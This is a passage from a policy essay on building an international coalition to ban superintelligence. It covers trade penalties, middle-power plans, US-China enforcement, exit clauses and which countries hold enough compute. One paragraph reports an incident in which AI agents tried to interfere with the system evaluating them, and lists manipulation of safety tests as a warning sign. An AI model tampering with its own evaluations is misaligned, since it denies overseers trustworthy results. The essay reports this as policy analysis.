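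Nordhaus assumes that countries outside the club don't retaliate, and proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. A coalition against superintelligence couldn't count on outsiders not retaliating, particularly if one of them were China or the United States.

Suppose that in the example with ten states, each outsider retaliates against the members and makes each of them 0.7 worse off. With six members, each would lose 2.8 to retaliation by the four outsiders and end up 0.3 worse off than with no treaty. A state would do better by joining only if at least eight others had already joined. Retaliation therefore raises the number of members needed from six to nine.

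Penalties may also hurt the members that impose them, even when nobody retaliates. Small tariffs are an exception in Nordhaus's model, where they benefit the countries that impose them. An export ban costs the exporter its sales, and a complete break in trade costs both sides much more. According to Barrett, larger temptations to free-ride call for larger punishments, which cost more to carry out and are therefore less credible as threats.

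A trade embargo does not always help a coalition. It is unnecessary if states would join without it, as capable states would if they trust one another to hold back. It is ineffective if too few states take part, for example when penalties from only three members leave an outsider better off than it would be inside the coalition. It is counterproductive if it costs members so much that they would rather have no treaty.

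This favours penalties that members would want to impose anyway. A ban on selling advanced chips to outsiders is the best candidate because it protects members directly, as the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol did. Members would lose sales, but selling the chips would undermine the ban on superintelligence that they had joined to uphold. A general embargo on an outsider that isn't building superintelligence would not directly protect members. It would also be expensive, and the outsider might doubt that it would last.

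### What membership could offer

A ban on superintelligence that works protects everybody, so the coalition can't reserve that protection for its members. Nordhaus notes that successful clubs provide something they can withhold from non-members at low cost. Computing power fits this description well, because the coalition would own most of it and could cut off a user within days.

Sharing the coalition's computing clusters with members, as MIRI proposes, would also be cheap. At the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier, 1,000 H100s running all year are worth about $17.5 million. Offering that many chips to each of 100 countries would take 100,000 chips and cost about $1.75 billion a year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that analysts expect five American technology companies to make over $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. The founders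 could easily afford this, especially if a halt to large training runs left them with spare chips.

A thousand supervised chips could matter to the hospitals and universities of a small country that has none, but they would not satisfy a government that wants its own AI industry. That government would also have to trust the coalition not to misuse what it learned from supervising the chips.

Benefits create disputes about who gets how much. Nordhaus gives the example of three countries that share a gain of 300 equally. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, and the third can then offer one of them a better deal. No division is stable if a majority can change it. A coalition could reduce the problem by fixing a simple rule in the treaty, such as allocating computing time in proportion to population, though the largest contributors would probably object.

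Paying countries in proportion to the trouble they could cause would be worse, because a government with no plans to build superintelligence could start a visible project just to be paid to abandon it. Giving every member benefits on the same terms, whether or not it has a project to abandon, doesn't reward this.

The proposed ban on importing AI services from outsiders is meant partly to protect members' companies. MIRI expects that companies outside the coalition could undercut them by avoiding the costs of safety and monitoring, and that companies in undecided countries would then lobby against joining. The ban would remove some of this advantage, and members' companies would probably support it. It would not affect a country with no AI services to sell, and it would hurt other outsiders most if the coalition included the largest markets.

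It could also become harder to maintain. If an outsider kept improving its AI while the coalition did not, businesses in member countries would want the better product, which their competitors abroad would have. Members might have to forgo a growing economic benefit for as long as the outsider escaped the other controls.

To make joining cheaper, MIRI wants the founders to pay most of the monitoring costs in the early years, when those costs are highest, and wealthier members to give lower-income countries money and technical assistance. The United States and China already have large intelligence services, so they could do the monitoring more cheaply than anyone else. This arrangement would spare the first small members the $425 million bill in the earlier example. But if a country knows it can join later on the same terms, it can put off the obligations of membership. The coalition could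 encourage countries to join early by reserving some of its computing time for those that do.

### Starting without the superpowers

Most of these proposals assume that the United States and China lead, but the plan for a coalition of middle powers assumes that neither takes part at first. Middle powers here means countries that have some economic and diplomatic weight but can't win a race to superintelligence or stop one alone. According to the plan, these countries face a bad choice. They can ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty once it has superintelligence. The plan's term for this is the "Vassal's Wager". Even as allies, they can't prevent the superpower from losing control of what it builds.

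Members would first agree to inspections and limits on AI development like those in the MIRI draft. They would then stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to countries that have not accepted the same limits, and restrict imports of those countries' AI services. The drafters point to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT, both of which restrict trade with outsiders.

If an outsider moved towards superintelligence, the members would impose the escalating penalties described earlier. They would also recognise especially dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack, so they could claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases. Because the members would act together, none would face the outsider's retaliation alone.

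The obligations would begin once the members accounted for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a country could show it was willing to take part without provoking a superpower or taking on the burdens of a coalition too weak to influence one. The drafters think a coalition of this size could put real pressure on the superpowers and could form without them.

Based on rough current figures, rich countries would probably find the population requirement harder to meet than the output requirement. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce more than a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates, but have less than a tenth of its people. They would need several large developing countries to join them. India has almost 18 percent of the world's population, so the European Union and India could probably meet both requirements.

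However, the threshold measures population and output rather than control over AI. The Montreal Protocol's threshold was based on consumption of the chemicals it regulated. A coalition could reach 20 percent of both population and output without South Korea's memory makers or Taiwan's chip factories. Also requiring the members to control at least one essential link in the chip supply chain would make the coalition harder to start but much stronger once formed.

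After that, the drafters expect the coalition to grow as the ten-state example suggests, because each new member makes trade within it more valuable and leaves less trade for outsiders. They hope the superpowers' rivalry will eventually help. If China joined, the United States would face a coalition containing its main rival and many of its trading partners, and China would face the same if the United States joined first. Either could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last one outside would be isolated. The rivalry could only help in this way if neither was already confident of winning the race.

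### Whether the United States could pick members off

A commenter on the plan objected that the United States has many ways to make individual members leave. The plan expects members to share the burden of retaliation, but the United States could pressure them one at a time and make leaving early attractive. China also has its own ways to make members leave.

Suppose ten countries each value the coalition at 5, and it needs at least eight of them to have any effect. The United States threatens one member with a loss of 7 if it stays. If that member bears the loss alone, it does better by leaving. If all ten share the loss, each bears only 0.7 and nobody leaves. But if the United States can threaten three members this way and none of them gets help, all three leave and the coalition fails because only seven remain.

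If Washington singled out one member and its exports fell, the others could share the loss by compensating it, but they couldn't easily share the loss of American protection. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States to protect them from nuclear-armed neighbours, and no payment from Brazil or Canada would replace that. Instead of threatening a member, the United States could offer it a reward for leaving, such as better access to chips.

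Amadori, one of the plan's drafters, called the objection a good point and said they hadn't had time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. In the example, a penalty above 2 would keep the threatened member in. But such penalties would make countries more reluctant to sign, and would do little to deter members from leaving if so many left that nobody remained to impose them.

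Amadori thinks the coalition ultimately depends on governments that are deeply convinced of the danger. Washington could easily lure away governments with shallower motives, but it would struggle to tempt one that expects even the best outcome of superintelligence to be an American world order in which its own state no longer exists in any real sense. This is the stronger half of the reply, but even a convinced government might free-ride by leaving if it thought the coalition would survive without it. It would have more reason to stay if the treaty lapsed whenever membership fell below the 20 percent thresholds, because its departure could then end the coalition.

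The plan allows for the possibility that economic isolation won't stop a superpower that thinks superintelligence is near. The commenter thought isolation could already fail when superintelligence seemed two to five years away. Amadori considered this reasonable, and would be surprised if the coalition formed early enough never to need its penalties. In the worse cases, he hopes economic measures would at least slow the superpowers' projects and give middle powers time to prepare a military threat. Few middle powers could make such a threat believable against a nuclear-armed superpower.

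Forethought gives middle powers almost the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, after which the United States might produce up to 99 percent of the world's output. It recommends that countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan help the United States, which needs them to beat China, in exchange for a share of the benefits.

Both strategies use the same bargaining power. A country that controls memory chips or lithography machines can offer them to the United States in return for a share of the wealth, or withhold them until the United States stops. Forethought's advice is more attractive to a government that believes Washington could control superintelligence and would keep its promises afterwards. A government that doubts either has reason to prefer the coalition, but also has to worry that other members will make their own deals with Washington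 first. The Canadian politicians who support ControlAI's statement have called for negotiations, which is much easier than maintaining export controls against the country that buys most of Canada's exports.

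## Keeping the major states together

A coalition led by the United States and China would be harder to break up from outside, but nobody could force either country to do its share. These two would supply most of the pressure on outsiders. In the first example, a threatened punishment of 10 did not stop the outsider, but a punishment of 24 would. If each leader supplies half of the 24 and one drops out, the punishment falls to 12 and the outsider tries to build. If the outsider can also shift its trade to the leader that dropped out, it loses even less.

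### Ways to break ranks without leaving

A leading state can remain a member and still undo the pressure by shielding a friendly government. After North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, China kept the UN Security Council from acting on the withdrawal until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. A delay that long would cover the entire 3.2-year training run in the earlier example.

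It can also sell the target what the coalition is trying to withhold. When Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25 percent cut of the sales, Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million for 2026 (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). Members of Congress from both parties objected, and a House committee advanced a bill that would let Congress block licences for such sales. In a coalition, the other leader would have to guess whether a reversal like this was about money or the start of a wider retreat.

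A third way is to move banned work abroad. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that chips that Chinese companies rent abroad supply two fifths of China's AI compute. It warns that the American rule of November 2026 could move the work from Malaysia to data centres near Washington, because the rule does not apply inside the United States.

A member of a ban could evade it by moving its own AI work to an outsider it protects. The draft agreement holds each member responsible for its part of a project split between countries, but inspectors have no right to enter an outsider's data centre. If one leading state hid work this way and the other discovered the site, the other would have to tolerate it or attack a place its partner was using. A treaty could narrow this gap by applying the same rules to every computing cluster that members own or rent abroad as to those at home.

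### How the superpowers restrained their own allies

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) combine two common explanations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: that it is a grand bargain most states accept willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers, and that it is a cartel the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers had to coerce some states, but that this was practical only because most complied voluntarily.

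An invented example shows how the two parts depend on each other. Suppose coercing one state costs 10 and the superpowers will spend at most 50 between them. Coercing three holdouts would cost 30. If one superpower shields one of the three, and four of that state's neighbours start weapons programmes in response, six states are left to coerce. That would cost 60, more than the superpowers will spend.

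The superpowers also had to trust each other to restrain their own allies. Suppose a superpower gains 2 if its own ally gets the bomb, loses 5 if its rival's ally does, and loses 1 by restraining its own ally. The table shows the result for one superpower.

| | Rival restrains its ally | Rival lets its ally arm |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains its own ally | −1 | −6 |
| Lets its own ally arm | 2 | −3 |

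Each superpower does better by letting its ally arm, whatever its rival does. But both prefer mutual restraint (−1 each) to two newly armed allies (−3 each). By colluding, each could restrain its own ally on condition that the other did the same. Julia Macdonald, reviewing the theory in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), explains that collusion let the superpowers share the burden of enforcement and kept either from exploiting the other.

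Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting selected allies have the bomb. The superpowers changed their minds because France and China became less obedient allies once they had nuclear weapons or were close to getting them. If an ally's bomb turns out to be worth 0 instead of 2 to a superpower, the gain from cheating on the deal falls from 3 to 1, while the loss if the deal collapses rises from 2 to 4.

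To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or broke it. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had not found.

Joint pressure from rival states stopped South Africa from carrying out a nuclear test in 1977 but did not end its weapons programme. That August, the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a test in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed the warning. Only Western governments had much influence in Pretoria, and the United States and its allies pressed South Africa until it abandoned the site. South Africa still built six bombs in secret, which it dismantled around 1990. Similar pressure would not be enough against superintelligence, because a coalition would have to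 stop the programme itself.

The collusion could lapse, as it did over India. In the late 1960s India's criticism of the NPT irritated the Soviet Union, which feared that West Germany would also refuse to sign. But when India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. West Germany had signed by then, and a nuclear India might help to balance China. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another of the reviewers, cites this as an example of how both superpowers enforced nonproliferation only when they had no more urgent concern. The United States set the issue aside in Pakistan for the same reason.

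Nuti also doubts that troublesome allies were the main reason for the NPT. He thinks the Soviet Union mainly wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and that the superpowers needed to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. If he is right, the United States and China might need a broader settlement of their rivalry before they could enforce anything together.

A leader that fears superintelligence has less reason to shield an ally than the Cold War superpowers had. India's bomb was unlikely to hit Moscow, but a superintelligence that escaped control in a friendly country would endanger that country's patron too. If an ally's success is worth −50 to the leader instead of 2, the leader restrains its ally whatever the rival does. But a leader that believes its ally would keep control of the superintelligence and share the results is again tempted to shield it.

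Even the nuclear bargain may be weakening. Chevreuil (2026), writing for the think tank CSIS, describes renewed American discussion of "friendly proliferation", in which the United States would let certain allies acquire nuclear weapons, or even help them do so. The Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint, warns that Russia and China could then face independent arsenals near their borders. It wants both countries to resume nuclear cooperation with the United States.

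### Rivals with a common enemy

MIRI's *The Coalition* presents wartime alliances as a better model than nonproliferation, because a ban on superintelligence would apply to the superpowers as well as everyone else. It lists rivals that fought on the same side: Athens and Sparta against Persia, Venice and Spain against the Ottoman Empire, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Such alliances can also require great sacrifices. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual output.

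These cases show that rivals can cooperate without trusting each other, but several of the alliances were fragile. Venice made a separate peace with the Ottomans in 1573, less than two years after Venice and Spain had defeated them at Lepanto. In January 1941 Chinese Nationalist troops attacked an allied Communist force while Japan still occupied much of the country. In 2018 Turkey attacked Kurdish fighters who were helping the United States against the Islamic State, and some of them left that campaign to defend their own territory.

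In most of these wars, the enemy had also made the danger obvious. The Soviet Union had a pact with Germany until Germany invaded it, and the United States stayed out of the fighting until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The MIRI author accepts that the threat from superintelligence may seem less clear, and expects it to become clearer with time. But the ban has to begin before anything as convincing as an invasion happens. If it works, it also prevents the events that would convince doubters, so they see only the benefits that members have given up.

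If only one of the two leaders is convinced of the danger, as in the paper's scenario, the alliance can still survive if that one compensates the other for staying. Suppose the ban deprives each of them of benefits worth 5 a year. The convinced member values the protection at 50 a year and the doubter values it at 2. The doubter stays if it receives at least 3 a year, far less than its partner's net gain of 45. The compensation might be money, technology or concessions in other disputes.

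The payment the doubter needs goes up as permitted AI falls further behind what unrestricted AI could have done. If the ban costs each member 20 a year, the doubter needs to be paid 18. Once it costs each of them more than 26, no payment can satisfy both. The doubter also has an incentive to exaggerate its doubts, and the convinced member can't easily tell by how much.

### When one member keeps the means to resume

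An outsider can damage the agreement between the leaders even if it never builds anything. If a leader isn't sure that the coalition can stop the outsider, it may want to be able to resume its own work quickly, for example by keeping spare chips or holding a research team together. The other leader may take this as preparation for cheating.

Suppose a leader loses 2 by maintaining such a reserve, and the reserve is worth 20 if somebody else starts building superintelligence and the coalition fails to stop them. A leader then keeps a reserve if it thinks the chance of that is above 10 percent. The first leader thinks the outsider has a 15 percent chance of escaping, so it keeps one. The second puts this chance at only 5 percent, which would not be enough by itself, but it also sees a 10 percent chance that its partner intends to break the agreement. The chance that the outsider, the partner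 or both escape is then 14.5 percent, so the second leader keeps a reserve too.

The first leader now has the same worry about the second, which raises its estimate from 15 to 23.5 percent. If the outsider's prospects, which started the suspicion, later fall to 5 percent, the first leader still suspects the second. Its estimate is then 14.5 percent, so it doesn't give up its reserve.

The example depends on a leader thinking it could build superintelligence and keep control of it. A government that expects any superintelligence to be fatal has no use for the ability to build one, and would do better to invest in ways of stopping the outsider. Keeping a reserve may therefore be a sign that a government takes the danger less seriously than it claims.

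Scher and colleagues expect each leader to assume the other is hiding chips, so they want inspectors to locate existing chips instead of relying on voluntary declarations. They also acknowledge that leaders may one day weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

The draft agreement lets existing data centres keep running under inspection, so every large member keeps computing power in reserve. A leader that expelled the inspectors could start a training run almost at once. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more if members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, but their draft keeps the hardware so that people can go on using today's AI.

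Technical locks might let members keep the chips with less risk. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt a partner's work by withholding them. Finke assumes no such system exists when the agreement begins. In that case, he thinks the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

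### Leaving the agreement

The draft agreement tries to prevent a member from leaving in order to build superintelligence. A member must give twelve months' notice and can leave only once the coalition has certified that it no longer has the capacity to build superintelligence. Article XII still allows sabotage and strikes against it after it leaves. A small state would therefore gain almost nothing by leaving, because it would lose access to the coalition's chips and still not be allowed to build.

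A great power probably would not accept these terms, or obey them once it had decided to leave. To meet them, the United States or China would have to dismantle much of its AI industry under the supervision of its main rival. If it gave notice and kept the hardware, the other could impose sanctions or attack, but both countries have nuclear weapons.

Other arms control treaties require much less of a state that withdraws. The NPT requires three months' notice and does not require the state to dismantle anything. North Korea claimed that its withdrawal took effect after one day, and according to Finke the United Nations still does not recognise the withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

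Finke expects a member to leave because an outsider is catching up. In his example, an outsider that had been far behind gets enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. This is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites.

With the 116-day run from the earlier example, the outsider would finish about eight months after it started building. A leader that gave twelve months' notice the day building started could not legally begin training until four months after the outsider had finished. It would probably break the treaty instead. With four months' notice, it could start training at about the same time as the outsider.

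The shorter period helps less if the departing member is itself the danger. If that member already had the chips and a data centre, it could finish eight months after giving notice instead of sixteen, halving the others' warning time.

Finke wants members to be able to stay ahead of the outsider, whereas Scher and colleagues want nobody to build superintelligence. If one outsider's progress entitles every member to resume building, that outsider can end the ban without building superintelligence itself. This is a strong reason not to let members leave the ban easily, provided the coalition can stop the outsider in some other way.

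Leaving out an exit clause wouldn't solve the problem. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw, under strict conditions, after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could count as such a change. Mentioning this possibility in the treaty would weaken the claim that nobody had foreseen it. A treaty with no exit clause might also attract fewer members and make those that did join more likely to cheat.

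A fixed term would be easier to accept, but developers that expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to resume. Finke proposes a fixed initial period with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. During that period, a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely continue.

### Bringing the United States and China into one agreement

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. Before they can enforce an agreement, they have to agree on its terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, by the political scientist James Fearon, treats bargaining and enforcement as linked stages of the same problem, in which making one easier can make the other harder. If a treaty will last for decades, its members have more to lose by breaking it, but each also has more reason to hold out for better terms before it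 signs.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

In an invented example, China values racing without a deal at 10, an equal deal at 8 and a deal that keeps it behind the United States at 6. To get China to accept the unequal deal, the United States would have to threaten it with a loss of more than 4, but a loss of more than 2 would be enough for the equal deal. Fair terms therefore make a threat more likely to succeed. The draft agreement's terms are partly fair in this sense, since Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead in AI among its drawbacks. That loss would make the agreement more attractive to China and harder for the United States to accept.

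In Gan's model, a country that fears superintelligence can't credibly threaten to resume racing. A threat to restrict chips also avoids this problem, because the more the United States feared superintelligence, the more reason it would have to keep chips from China if China refused to stop.

Sceptics can point to the 2025 trade war, when Washington last put heavy economic pressure on Beijing. China retaliated effectively enough to make Trump back down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. Evan Medeiros, a former White House adviser on Asia, said in the Trivium China Podcast episode *Nobody Knows Where the Line Is, and That's the Problem* that the US-China relationship is at an unstable equilibrium. China now targets supplies that matter to American national security, and neither side knows how much the other will tolerate.

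A broader cut in trade would also be expensive. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, puts the cost to the United States of breaking sharply with the Chinese economy at more than $1 trillion in lost sales over a decade. He adds that developing countries would not choose between two economic blocs. But he notes that Xi needs foreign trade and investment for growth at home, so a narrower threat might influence him.

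The threat works only if the United States can withdraw it once China agrees. GZERO Media expects Congress to add further export controls to the annual defence bill. If those controls became law and stayed in force whatever China did, the president could not offer to lift them in return for a deal, and China would have less reason to make one.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, who used to head Israel's authority against money laundering, focuses more on enforcement. Wagman thinks the two countries need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate its own safety tests, rather than negotiate a speed limit. If these signs showed that danger was outpacing safeguards, both countries would slow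 or pause specified kinds of work. Cheating would have to be detectable and have consequences serious enough to make complying the better choice.

This is easier for both governments to accept than an immediate ban because it requires less of them. But many of the warning signs would appear inside companies, where a rival government would find them much harder to see than a data centre. Wagman acknowledges that independent evaluators inside an American company would not reassure Beijing. The two governments might also disagree about whether a sign had appeared. Wagman cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, which one government could consider a reason to brake and the other a software fault.

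The pact would also need a rule for warning signs that appear in a third country. If the United States and China slowed down and that country did not, it could catch up with both.

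## Which countries the coalition cannot leave out

The time an outsider would need to catch up depends on which countries pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused and no other country did, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years.

Both figures measure how long it takes to match the best existing models. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how far those models are from superintelligence, so the first one could come much later. They took the figures from a 2025 comparison of each country's best models, which covers a period when all the developers were still working.

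### How far behind the next developers are

The six-month estimate has held up well. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the American lead at around 6.5 months. The Institute calculates that the United States' roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute would by itself give it a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up about half of that by training their models on the output of American ones. If American companies halted but kept selling access to their existing models, the 6.5-month figure would apply. If they withdrew the models, catching up might take longer, though Chinese companies could still use the output they had already collected.

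Users notice a smaller difference. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a site where people compare answers from competing models, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model only about 56 percent of the time. But a joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models. Arena scores may understate the gap in more dangerous abilities.

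The estimate of a couple of years for everyone else rests on less evidence. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. According to Brookings, South Korea's science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones.

Europe's best-known developer is the French company Mistral. According to Brookings, it relies increasingly on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for financing and business. Mistral still develops its own models, but it now also hosts other companies' models and sells computing capacity. It is clearly behind the leading Chinese developers, though its lag is hard to express in months. A lag of a couple of years is plausible, provided that Mistral could replace the American suppliers it would lose in a halt.

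In another sense, a couple of years is too long, because Kimi K3 is open-weight and a French or Korean company can already download a model close to the Chinese frontier. It would need that time to learn how to build a better one.

### The likeliest outsiders

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not from their share of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so 18 percent is at least 2.7 million. The training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example needed 100,000 H100-equivalents for four months.

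The table covers the outsiders most likely to be capable of building superintelligence. The warhead numbers are rounded public estimates for 2025.

| Country | AI hardware | Developers | Warheads | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Small share of the world's AI clusters | Mistral | 290 | American chips, European trade |
| Britain | 1.4 gigawatts expected by 2030 | Google DeepMind, under American ownership | 225 | American chips and missiles |
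| India | About 240,000 H100-equivalents | Very large IT workforce, few large models | 180 | American chips and customers |
| Russia | Few advanced chips, no reliable count | Yandex, Sberbank | 4,300 | Trade with China |
| Israel | No reliable count | Strong research and chip design | 90, undeclared | American weapons |
| South Korea | Over 260,000 Nvidia chips promised in 2025 | Eight notable models in 2025 | None | American protection, trade with both leaders |
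| Japan | 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips planned for one project | Noetra, a national robotics venture | None | American protection, trade with both leaders |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Very large plans | State-backed laboratories | None | American chips and protection |

An outsider is dangerous if it has chips and researchers, wants to build superintelligence, and can resist pressure. France may come closest to meeting these conditions. It controls its own nuclear weapons, does most of its trade within Europe, and has a government that dislikes following Washington. According to Brookings, France at first opposed European participation in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that the EU joined in June 2026.

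France's weakness is hardware. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that France, Germany and Japan, traditional leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters. The EU is now seeking bids for up to seven very large data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors. Brookings considers these sums small beside what American companies spend. But half of the €30 billion would buy about 500,000 H100s at $34,000 each. Those could finish the example run in just over three weeks, so a coalition would have to act before the chips arrived.

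India's chips could finish the same run in about seven weeks if someone brought them all together. This assumes that India has 1.6 percent of the world's computing power, as the Indian news site ABP Live reported in October 2026. According to the same article, India's total data-centre capacity is expected to rise from 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to as much as 10 in 2030. Much of the investment comes from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so during a halt Washington could order the owners of many Indian data centres to stop. India's government could also seize the buildings.

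Britain shows why it matters who owns the hardware and the companies. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between countries where a company has its headquarters and countries where it operates. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a headquarters nor local operations prove that a government has control. An American halt would bind Google and therefore Google DeepMind, but DeepMind's London researchers could resign and work for somebody else. Britain is unlikely to encourage this against American wishes, because it leases the missiles for its nuclear weapons from the United States.

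Russia is the most hostile of the nuclear-armed outsiders and probably has the least hardware for its size. Western export bans cut it off from advanced chips in 2022, and many of its programmers left the country. It would become much more dangerous if China supplied it with chips, or if better methods made large numbers of them unnecessary.

Israel has plenty of AI talent. Safe Superintelligence, an American company founded in 2024 to build superintelligence, put one of its first two offices in Tel Aviv. A government that feels surrounded by enemies might badly want such a system. But Israel depends on American weapons, and it would need to import nearly all its AI chips.

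South Korea and Japan may be the most capable countries after the two leaders, but they are also among the easiest to bring into the coalition. They have no nuclear weapons, rely on the United States for defence, and sell more than a third of their exports to the United States and China combined. Japan's planned cluster would use Rubin chips, which are more powerful than H100s. If each Rubin did the work of five H100s, the cluster would finish the example run in 12 weeks.

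The Gulf states have money and electricity, but estimates of their computing power vary widely. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United Arab Emirates with 23 million H100-equivalents, more than the 15 million Epoch AI counted worldwide, so it must include unfinished sites. It lists 6.4 gigawatts of power for those sites. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) ranks Britain third worldwide in 2030 with 1.4 gigawatts, so its figure for the Emirates must be lower. War could also delay construction. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

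Most other countries have neither the chips nor the researchers to build superintelligence, so if they refused to sign, the coalition would lose little more than some monitoring.

The coalition needs countries that own few AI companies but host many chips. Relative to the size of their economies, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips, McGuire told ChinaTalk. If China joined a halt, their Chinese customers would leave but the chips would stay, and data-centre owners left without customers might accept new ones without checking what they planned to do. MIRI considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, and these four qualify even though none of them is likely to build superintelligence itself.

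### Five possible coalitions

The table compares five coalitions. The catch-up times refer to today's best models, not to superintelligence. Those in the first and third rows come from the estimates above, and the others are rough judgements.

| Coalition | Who could still build | With what hardware | Time to catch up | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | China, then others | 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips | About 6 months | American export controls and sanctions |
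| United States and allies | China | 1.7 million at home, plus Huawei's output | 6 to 13 months | No foreign chips, memory or machines |
| United States and China | South Korea, Japan, France, Britain, India | Part of 2.7 million, in many countries | A couple of years if nobody enforces the halt | Trade with both leaders, access to American chips |
| Those two and the chip-making states | France, Britain, India, Israel, the Gulf states, Russia | Chips they already own | Several years or more with strict enforcement | Near-total chip embargo, sanctions, sabotage |
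| Middle powers alone | United States and China | Over 80 percent of the world's computing power | None needed, since they lead | Lithography machines, memory, access to markets |

The Chinese figure comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimated it independently from the supply of chips and from the compute Chinese models need, and got roughly 2.8 million both ways. ChinaTalk still expects the true number to be quite different, because nobody outside China knows how many chips Chinese companies rent or smuggle.

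If America's allies joined it in a halt, they could cut China off from most of its rented chips, about two fifths of the total, but China would still have about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at home. Together these could in theory finish the example run in a week, but they are scattered among many owners and data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI. Even so, the Chinese government could organise enough of these chips for a very large run, and an embargo could not prevent it.

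China's entry makes the largest difference because China is the only outsider that is close behind and the only one with a substantial chip industry of its own. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands then matter because they supply chips, memory and chipmaking machines to everyone else. South Korea and Japan could also try to build superintelligence themselves.

The United States and China could partly control these suppliers without their consent. Brookings notes that American rules already cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC also sells most of its AI chips to American companies and would have little commercial reason to risk that business by supplying Mistral. But a company that obeys reluctantly won't look hard for smugglers. The main reason to want Taiwan and South Korea in the coalition is that members would have to admit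 inspectors to their factories.

If the middle powers formed a coalition on their own, the United States and China would still be working towards superintelligence. A ban on selling them lithography machines and memory would slow the growth of their computing power, but they could go on using what they have. Brookings expects that even a modest joint AI effort by middle powers would lead the United States to respond with tariffs, licence conditions on chips, or pressure through its military alliances. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to tell governments that Pax Silica members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft doesn't name China, so it could apply to a coalition of middle powers too.

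Forethought thinks middle powers could press the United States for a pause, but that it might refuse. Their strongest threat, in Forethought's view, is to sell chips and machines to China instead. That threat may win them a share of the benefits of American AI, but it is useless for a ban because carrying it out would speed up China's AI development. Forethought also suggests that allies demand a way to disable American data centres if the United States breaks its promises. This would suit a ban better, but the United States would have to agree to it while it was still ahead.

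### How small risks add up

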